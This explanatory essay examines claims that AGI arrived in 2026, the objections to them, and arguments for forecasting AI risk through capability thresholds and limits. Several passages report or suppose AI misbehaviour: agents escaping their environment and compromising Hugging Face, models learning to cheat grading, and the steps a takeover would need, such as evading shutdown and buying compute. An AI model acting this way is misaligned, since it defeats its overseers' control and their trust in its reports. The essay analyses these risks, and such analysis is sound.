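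2. There is no sharp threshold between them, but people can recognise clear cases without one. What matters is breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real strength within them.
3. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or masters everything.
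4. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
5. Today's models show so much of this evidence that general intelligence is the best explanation for it.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Erika Johnson, who described the work for UC San Diego, explains that the evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think current models meet both. They do not require the highest tier,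 revolutionary scientific discovery, because very few humans reach it.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." LeCun could accept that sentence and still say that neither humans nor models are general. Chen and colleagues call the view that humans lack general intelligence coherent, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

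Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. Three concern understanding: that models only parrot their training data, know only words, and have no model of the world. They reply that success on new problems counts against parroting, that human language has patterns rich enough to capture much of how the world works, and that having a world model only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different. A model that can predict what happens to a glass dropped on a pillow instead of a tile floor has a world model in this sense.

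Critics also say that the models lack a body, goals of their own and a sense of self. Chen and colleagues reply that humans happen to have these features but intelligence does not need them. To the complaint that models learn inefficiently, they answer that slow learners can become experts. When critics point out that models state falsehoods confidently, they respond that people have false memories too. They also reject the objection that models have not brought the promised economic benefits, because they consider profit a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition. To those who find machine intelligence too alien to count, they reply that humans also lack abilities that other species have, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms.

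### Can good answers come from something unintelligent?

Many philosophers were unconvinced. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that nobody can define intelligence by output alone. If a program looked up its replies in a huge table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation, it would converse perfectly, but Maudlin says only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

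No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant to a definition. This is correct, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without defining intelligence by it. A real model can't be using a complete table, because it runs on computers far too small to hold one, so it must rely on patterns that carry over from one case to another. This leaves open whether using such patterns amounts to intelligence, and Maudlin thinks it does not.

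Maudlin also argues that how something was made is evidence about what it is. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but would look more carefully after hearing that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Likewise, a good answer from a person without a phone is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a program that a large team built to produce such answers.

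This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the *Nature* argument, because it gives a reason other than prejudice to judge machines by stricter standards. It justifies testing models on unfamiliar problems and longer tasks, and studying how they reach their answers. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a commenter cited research that found signs of models planning ahead internally, but also evidence against models having a consistent picture of the world. The evidence beyond models' output is therefore mixed so far.

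In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no alternative to explaining human behaviour by intelligence, because we do not fully know how human minds work. But we know that engineers trained language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence.

But explaining how a system works does not show that it lacks intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of cells and chemistry, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but would recognise a system as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. That standard is nearly impossible for a machine to meet, because everything it does results from its mechanism. Bergen also points out that researchers lack a detailed account of how the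 models' abilities emerged. Knowing how a model was trained does not explain how it solves a geometry problem.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that minds depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. Functionalists can still reject Maudlin's table, because most of them care about how a system's internal states work together as well as what it says.

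### Failures outside the tests

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the more practical objection that people who say AGI exists mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Researchers can test this without first settling what intelligence is.

A commenter on Leiter Reports gives an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the animal well but misplaced most of the labels, such as an "ear" label that pointed to a foot. A computer vision engineer replied that developers had probably trained the image software and the language model separately before connecting them, and expected a fix within one to three years. That may be right, but the claim in *Nature* was about models that already existed. A young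 child can point to a possum's ear, so the failure counts against those models, even if it is weak evidence about later ones.

Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs the blog, describes a shortcoming that may be harder to fix. He says language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Policy or politics sometimes sways judges, but they leave this out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions can't learn those reasons from them. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, since a brilliant foreigner who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake. The difference may not matter to an employer, because a lawyer needs to know what persuades judges.

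Some critics accept that people make mistakes too, but think models make a worse kind. One commenter on Daily Nous argued that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. If so, the comparison with human false memories is incomplete. People can work around a colleague's weaknesses if they know where to expect them, so a model that is wrong less often than a person may still need more checking.

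### Does the definition shift?

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues change their standard partway through. They begin with the usual description of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement anthropocentric (biased towards humans). But they chose a definition based on humans, which a very intelligent disembodied alien might fail. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the article for slipping from general intelligence to AGI.

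Story is right that the argument needs one standard throughout. Chen and colleagues could meet this requirement by limiting AGI to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues do. Their conclusion would then be narrower, and it would not show that machines now match the full range of human abilities.

Their main example is Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that Hawking still had a body and pursued his own aims. Conner thinks the real reason to require a body is that general intelligence depends on getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. That is a better argument, but a system can do this without a physical body. A coding agent adapts to feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, and Astra did so when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games.

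Conner also thinks general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent even if it only answered questions. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that the Greeks thought the oracle had its own purposes and chose to wait for questions. According to this commenter, a system that only carries out other people's goals is a versatile tool, and the intelligence belongs to the user. In a truly new situation, nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence must decide what is worth doing.

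Requiring AGI to choose all its own goals is too strict. A junior accountant whose boss sets every assignment still needs intelligence to decide how to carry it out. Models can already break an assignment into smaller goals and change course when one fails. Another commenter adds that developers have a safety reason to keep models from choosing their own larger aims, so their lack of such aims may be more a product decision than a technical limit. Still, OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so anyone using that definition can't ignore agency.

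The objection that models need far more data than people to learn is harder to answer. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues reply that evolution had already prepared the child's brain over billions of years. They add that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took one.

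The chess comparison works for one skill, but general intelligence also includes learning new ones. Someone who needed ten years to learn each game would master only a handful in a lifetime. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, though what it learns this way usually doesn't last. Elisa Freschi therefore goes too far when she argues on Daily Nous that the gap shows a difference in kind, with babies recognising patterns and models relying on sheer quantity. Inefficient learning still counts directly against a claim to AGI under Chollet's definition, or under Joscha Bach's similar standard of learning well from little data, while under OpenAI's definition it matters only if it affects the work.

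### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman presented his verdict on Astra as a personal view and added that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI. Huang made his statement three days later without any such qualification.

Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, but he was using the billion-dollar-company test, which Fortune (2026) called a very unusual definition and traced to his interviewer, Lex Fridman. Unless Huang had changed his standard, AGI could not have arrived in March and again with Astra in September. TechSpot (2026) wrote that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

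Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web (2026). The site contrasts Huang with Jakub Pachocki, who runs the research that produced Astra. Pachocki thinks that nobody is ready for what already exists and that development should slow down. Both men consider Astra very capable, so their disagreement about what to do next does not depend on whether it is AGI.

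Accounts differ on what Brockman meant. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no particular definition, test or standard of evidence in either man's statement. Walsh applied a demanding standard, telling Information Age, "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities." Brockman and Walsh could both be right, because a machine can be smarter than most people at most things and still fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy.

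### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs the research conferences that grew out of Goertzel's movement, published a report a week after Astra's launch. The report compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", although the Society might be expected to welcome an announcement of AGI.

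The proposed tests differ widely. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines have to do the jobs people are paid for. A chatbot could pass Turing's test without being able to attempt Wozniak's.

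For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. Its available results were uneven. Astra was almost perfect at advanced mathematics, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automation of office work. The low office-work score matters most for OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

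The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Although the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, it does not show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

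### The Marcus-Brundage bet

When Marcus answered Huang, he pointed to the ten tests he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. They come from a bet the two made at the end of 2024 about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
- Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and the characters' motives.
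- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.
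- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.

Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them. He gave Marcus ten-to-one odds. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%. But people also make bets for charity to encourage clear predictions, so he may be less confident than the odds suggest.

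The bet is still open. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the proof-conversion task is achievable, though one proof does not show that a model can convert any proof it is given. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Success at the tasks that call for prize-winning work also depends heavily on the judges' taste.

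Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of the ten require work worthy of a major prize, so a system that did all the others would score only seven and Brundage would lose. An ordinary educated adult could probably manage about four: the film, the novel, the obituary and the video game. Success at eight would be strong evidence of broad ability, as Marcus and Brundage intend, but a system could match an educated adult with a score well below eight.

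But the bet has an advantage over the September declarations because Marcus and Brundage wrote down the tasks, threshold and deadline before either could know the result. Neither can now change the definition of success to suit the next model.

### What a yes or a no would settle

If Chen and colleagues are right, people are wrong to call AGI fake on the grounds that no present system qualifies or that none ever could, at least under the definition used in *Nature*. The complaint that companies misuse the term could still be correct.

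AGI could still be a meaningful idea if Chen and colleagues are wrong. Story, for example, must understand what the definition requires to be able to say that an alien without a body would fail it.

Maudlin and Vannacci deny that good output is enough for intelligence, but neither disputes that the models produce it. Android Authority reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A program that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous to the hospital whether or not Maudlin would call it intelligent.

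## The view that AI risk can be forecast before the capability exists

Most warnings about AI concern systems that nobody can test because they haven't been built. A hospital can test today whether Astra can break into its computers, but it can't run that test on a future system. People who issue these warnings think they can infer enough about the next few years from recent progress to justify preparing now. Whether they are right depends more on a few claims about growth, harm and time than on the meaning of "AGI".

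### Five premises and a conclusion

Forecasters word the argument in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. AI capabilities have grown along lines that researchers can measure. (Empirical)
2. The causes of this growth, such as more computing power and better training methods, will probably persist for some years. (Empirical)
3. Some of the abilities that further growth would bring are dangerous. (Mostly empirical)
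4. Safeguards against them take longer to build than the time between the first clear sign of the ability and the harm. (Empirical)
5. It is worth paying for some protection against a serious harm that may never happen. (Value judgement)
6. Therefore, some safeguards have to begin on the strength of a forecast. (Conclusion)

Forecasters often leave out the value judgement, perhaps because it seems obvious, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone could accept all the facts and still refuse to pay, because the same money could save children from malaria this year or because slower AI might delay a cure. Calling an ability dangerous also requires a judgement about what counts as harm. Almost everyone would agree that a month-long power cut is harmful, but people might disagree about whether it would be harmful for machines to do most office work.

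The argument covers only harms that are hard to undo and slow to guard against. After a flood killed more than 300 people in eastern England in 1953, London took almost thirty years to get a working barrier across the Thames. By contrast, a company whose chatbot insults its customers can often fix it within days, so it can wait for complaints.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks controlling advanced AI is a problem that will take a long time to solve. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

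### Naming the ability instead of AGI

None of the premises mentions AGI. A forecaster can replace the word with a capability threshold, a specific dangerous or transformative ability, named in advance, that triggers safeguards when a system reaches it. Several AI companies already use such thresholds, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In its example of a test for biological weapons, novices simulate the crucial steps, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% of the novices without the model succeed and 30% of those with it do, evaluators have learned something important about the danger without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

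Companies can attach promises to such thresholds, in the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, points out that conditional commitments suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. People can sign one whether they expect models to reach the threshold next year or never.

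But a company that makes a conditional promise still has to forecast. Suppose it promises to protect a model from theft by foreign spies once the model can design a weapon, and the protection takes two years to install. If the company starts installing it only when a model passes a test for that ability, it must either withhold the model for two years or break its promise. To avoid this choice, it has to estimate two years ahead when a model will pass.

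The promises also depend on good tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that companies justify releasing a model partly by setting an upper limit on the risk it poses. A test can support such a limit only while models fail it. If a model cannot complete a simplified attack, it probably cannot complete a real one. Once it completes the simplified attack, evaluators need a harder test to find the limit of its ability.

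Automated AI research is the threshold that worries many forecasters most, because a system that reached it could bring all the others closer. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes at length in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good's definition is broader than most definitions of AGI, but his argument requires only the ability to design machines, so a program that was superb at AI research could start the same process even if it were hopeless at everything else.

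Forecasts about this threshold have also been specific enough to be proven wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that the company later expected only that AI might do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, alongside human staff. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has since warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

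*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above "a specified capability level" is developed. A government could write such a level into law without defining AGI, but it would still have to choose the level and find a way to measure it.

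Measuring it from outside is difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mainly because of help from AI. Salvaggio stresses that METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic, which was about to sell its shares, for much of the evidence about this threshold.

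### Which dangers need breadth

A list of separate abilities is enough to forecast some dangers. An AI needs skill with computers to break into a power grid, but it doesn't need to understand films or make coffee. Predictions of mass unemployment depend on how broadly AI can learn as well as on its skill at today's jobs. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and only about 2% did in 2000, but most of the people whom machines replaced found other work that farm machines could not do. If an AI learned new jobs as fast as people do, it could do that other work too.

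Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have disagreed about how broad an AI's abilities need to be. One asked whether it matters that AI is ten years away from mastering "a few weird holdout tasks" if it outperforms people at everything else. Others replied that it matters a great deal, because people who are better at something useful can still earn a living and bargain. Both sides have a point. A machine that did nine-tenths of office work would disrupt millions of lives even if the last tenth kept some people employed. But whether human labour keeps any value could depend on that last tenth.

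Takeover requires a combination of skills. A system that escaped human control and stayed free would have to obtain money and computing power, evade or resist attempts to shut it down, and keep to a plan for months. Axios reports that Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Such an agent could do without many human abilities, such as writing a good novel, and it could pay people to do physical work. But it might still fail if it could not learn from its mistakes, even if it had every other skill it needed.

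Testing skills one at a time can therefore overstate or understate the risk. A model might pass a test of a dangerous-sounding skill but lack something else that an attack requires. It might also score just below the threshold on four separate tests but be dangerous when it combines the four skills or works with other models.

Ball's own main worry depends on AI that can do an even wider range of work. Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, which gave ordinary people some power over them. If machines could do all this work, a government might no longer need its people's consent. A ruler who could automate the tax office but not the army would still need soldiers. But the public's position could weaken long before automation was complete, since a strike by tax officials would no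 longer put pressure on the government.

Forecasters can still express these dangers as thresholds, such as whether AI can do 90% of the jobs in a government without human help and learn most new ones within a month. That is effectively a definition of AGI. Forecasters lose nothing by dropping the term when the danger comes from a single skill, but they need some measure of breadth, whatever they call it, for arguments about unemployment, takeover and political power.

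### From "fake" to "harmless"

The argument for forecasting AI risk does not depend on the term "AGI", so calling AGI fake does not refute it, though some meanings of "fake" weaken parts of it. If "fake" means that no present system is AGI, engineers may still build one in three years, and a system short of AGI may still be dangerous. If it means that AGI is impossible, that rules out dangers that require the full range of human abilities, but a machine could still be superhuman at hacking.

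If "AGI" has no definite meaning, forecasters who use the term have to restate their claims, which may still hold. People disagree about what counts as a "chemical" in food, but arsenic is poisonous regardless. If the term mainly helps companies raise money, the public has good reason to distrust their announcements, but that doesn't change whether a model has broken into a test network.

Some political dismissals of AGI are about the speed of progress. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on social media that imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, wrote that month that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company had used self-improving AI to leave its rivals behind. They were right, on most definitions, that AGI did not arrive in 2025. A disappointing model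 is some evidence against very rapid progress, but it can't refute a forecast for several years later.

Donald Trump made a more sweeping remark on 14 September 2026, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). This denies the danger itself, regardless of one's view of AGI. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). The two remarks do not strictly conflict, because some guardrails make sense even if AI will not destroy humanity.

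That same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to cheat the grading. The warning does not depend on a definition of AGI, and it includes a deadline and a mechanism that researchers can look for. However, it does not give a numerical probability, and Christiano's reputation does not make it correct.

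The dismissers' best defence is that they have seen the trend but deny that it leads to the outcome others fear. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes this position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI tools are transforming research and expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he denies that self-improvement will lead to a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly.

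Simple arithmetic gives his position some support. If AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, but the other 20% still has to wait for chips and long experiments, the whole process goes only about 3.6 times as fast. That is not an explosion, but it would fit five years of progress into about seventeen months, which is alarming if safeguards take three years to build.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that large language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization or reliability. If so, rising test scores show progress towards something other than AGI. The claim about generalization is now hard to defend, since Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, but large language models still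 lack lasting memory.

How well this defence works depends on the danger. An AI that tried to seize power would have to be very reliable, because one obvious failure could alert everyone, whereas a criminal with an unreliable hacking program can run it again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%. Unsolved problems in AI research are therefore much better evidence against a takeover than against a wave of computer crime.

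### Szilard and the moonshine

People who argue that a danger can be foreseen often cite nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that splitting atoms was a poor way to produce energy and that anyone who looked for a source of power there was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany earlier that year and was then in London, read about the speech and was annoyed by it.

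Rutherford had good reasons. Experimenters split atoms by firing protons at them. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard instead thought about neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard realised that an element which gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be more than 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

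Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His experiments with beryllium and indium failed, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and told the Admiralty to ignore his letter. By March he and Walter Zinn had found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. He tried to persuade other physicists to keep such results secret, but a French team published theirs. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the first atomic bombs fell on Japan in August 1945.

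Szilard understood the danger more than five years before anybody knew of a material that could produce it. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933 but assumed that every other method would share their limits. People make the same mistake when they infer from a current model's failures that no later model will succeed.

Szilard could state exactly what had to be true for a bomb to be possible, and one measurement could confirm it. The comparison with AI is weak on this point because no equally precise theory predicts from test scores when a model could automate AI research.

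Citing only successful forecasts like this one would also mislead, because people remember the forecasts that came true. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. He was as distinguished as Szilard and understood the physics, but two decades passed without a fusion power station. Even Szilard looked wrong for five years, and he would probably be forgotten if uranium gave off fewer neutrons. Suppose a hundred scientists each predict a world-changing technology and five are right. A book about those five would make scientific foresight look infallible, when its success rate was 5%. Szilard's story shows that an eminent expert can wrongly dismiss a real danger, but not how often that happens.

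### When preparation is worth its cost

A government does not need to be sure that a danger is real before it prepares. On a simple view, preparation is worthwhile when

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost.

In an invented example, a cyberattack by advanced AI would cost a country $500 billion. For $2 billion, the country could replace its most vulnerable systems and avert a tenth of the loss, or $50 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 4%, since 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. Halting AI development would avert 80% of the loss, or $400 billion, but cost $100 billion in lost benefits. A halt is therefore worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%, since 25% of $400 billion is $100 billion.

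| Probability of the attack | Expected saving from preparing (cost: $2 billion) | Expected saving from a halt (cost: $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $200 billion |

Someone who puts the probability of an AI disaster at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should both want to prepare, but only the second should want a halt. One Astral Codex Ten reader complained that people defend their warnings by saying that even a 10% risk is too high, then give up artistic projects or redirect their donations as if disaster were nearly certain. Another answered that if 10% is enough to justify a policy, a person who privately believes 90% can fairly argue from the lower figure. The reply is correct for that policy, but more drastic policies need a higher probability and a separate defence.

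The formula so far ignores time. Suppose the probability is 10% and the country can either prepare now or wait for an unmistakable warning. Preparing now costs $2 billion and saves $5 billion on average, a net gain of $3 billion. If the country waits, it pays only if the warning comes, so the expected cost falls to $0.2 billion. If there is still enough time to finish the work, the net gain from waiting is $4.8 billion, and waiting is better. But if the work takes three years and the warning comes only a few months ahead, a late start might avert 2% of the loss instead of 10%. The net gain from waiting is then only $0.8 billion, so the country would do better to prepare now and gain $3 billion.

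In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if a late start preserves at least 64% of the protection. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about what to do if they expect different amounts of warning.

Critics object that the formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. If human extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it is worth 10,000 lives on average. Anyone could demand money for an absurd precaution by inventing a bigger catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

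Forecasters of AI risk can reply that their probabilities are not tiny. Christiano's "high risk" within three years is far above one in a trillion, and people buy insurance against house fires that are far less likely than 10%. They can add that nobody has evidence fine enough to tell one chance in a trillion from zero, and that someone could tell an equally unsupported story in which the precaution itself causes disaster. These replies work for people who can give evidence for a probability of at least a few percent, but not for someone who argues that "even one in a billion would be enough" when the evidence is questioned.

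Estimates of the share of the loss averted also deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The share could even be negative, for example if one company slowed down and a less careful rival took the lead.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, January 2025), written by about a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty countries, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so they often have to decide what to do before much scientific evidence exists. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared, or even make protection impossible.

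The dilemma doesn't always favor caution. Unnecessary rules also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug, and bad rules can be hard to repeal. Bengio and colleagues mention two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can build early-warning systems and tie particular measures to new evidence of risk, or they can require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Early warning gives a longer notice period, which was worth billions in the example above. If proof of safety is required and the evidence is unclear, the developer has to wait instead of the public bearing the risk.

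Both approaches need data, and AI companies hold most of it. Until late 2026, they rarely published the figures that best tracked their own progress.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released some of those figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by its chief scientist, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that always split its prediction equally between four words would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous body of text, so progress at prediction should show where the whole field is heading.

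In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be logarithms of perplexity, also called the loss, because perplexity is never below 1. If they are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.2. Stanciuc associates the drops with new skills: first fluent conversation, then expert hacking, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics.

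Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they understand their models' behaviour and can monitor it better. A week later, Altman and Brockman endorsed the approach and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would loosen the limits on superintelligence as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. Their reason for limits, which applies even to well-behaved AI, is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

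The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* had already called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and conceded that nobody yet knew how to design it.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to which dangerous ability will come next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A company might correctly forecast that its next model will score 0.75 without knowing whether that model could automate AI research. Scores are hard to compare between companies too, because companies divide text into different units and test on different data.

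Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code.

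*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

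Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with little effort by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone might push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. This is a serious objection to using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose doing that.

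Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are much closer to the dangers forecasters describe. They are also harder to measure, and a company that did not want to slow down could dispute the results for months.

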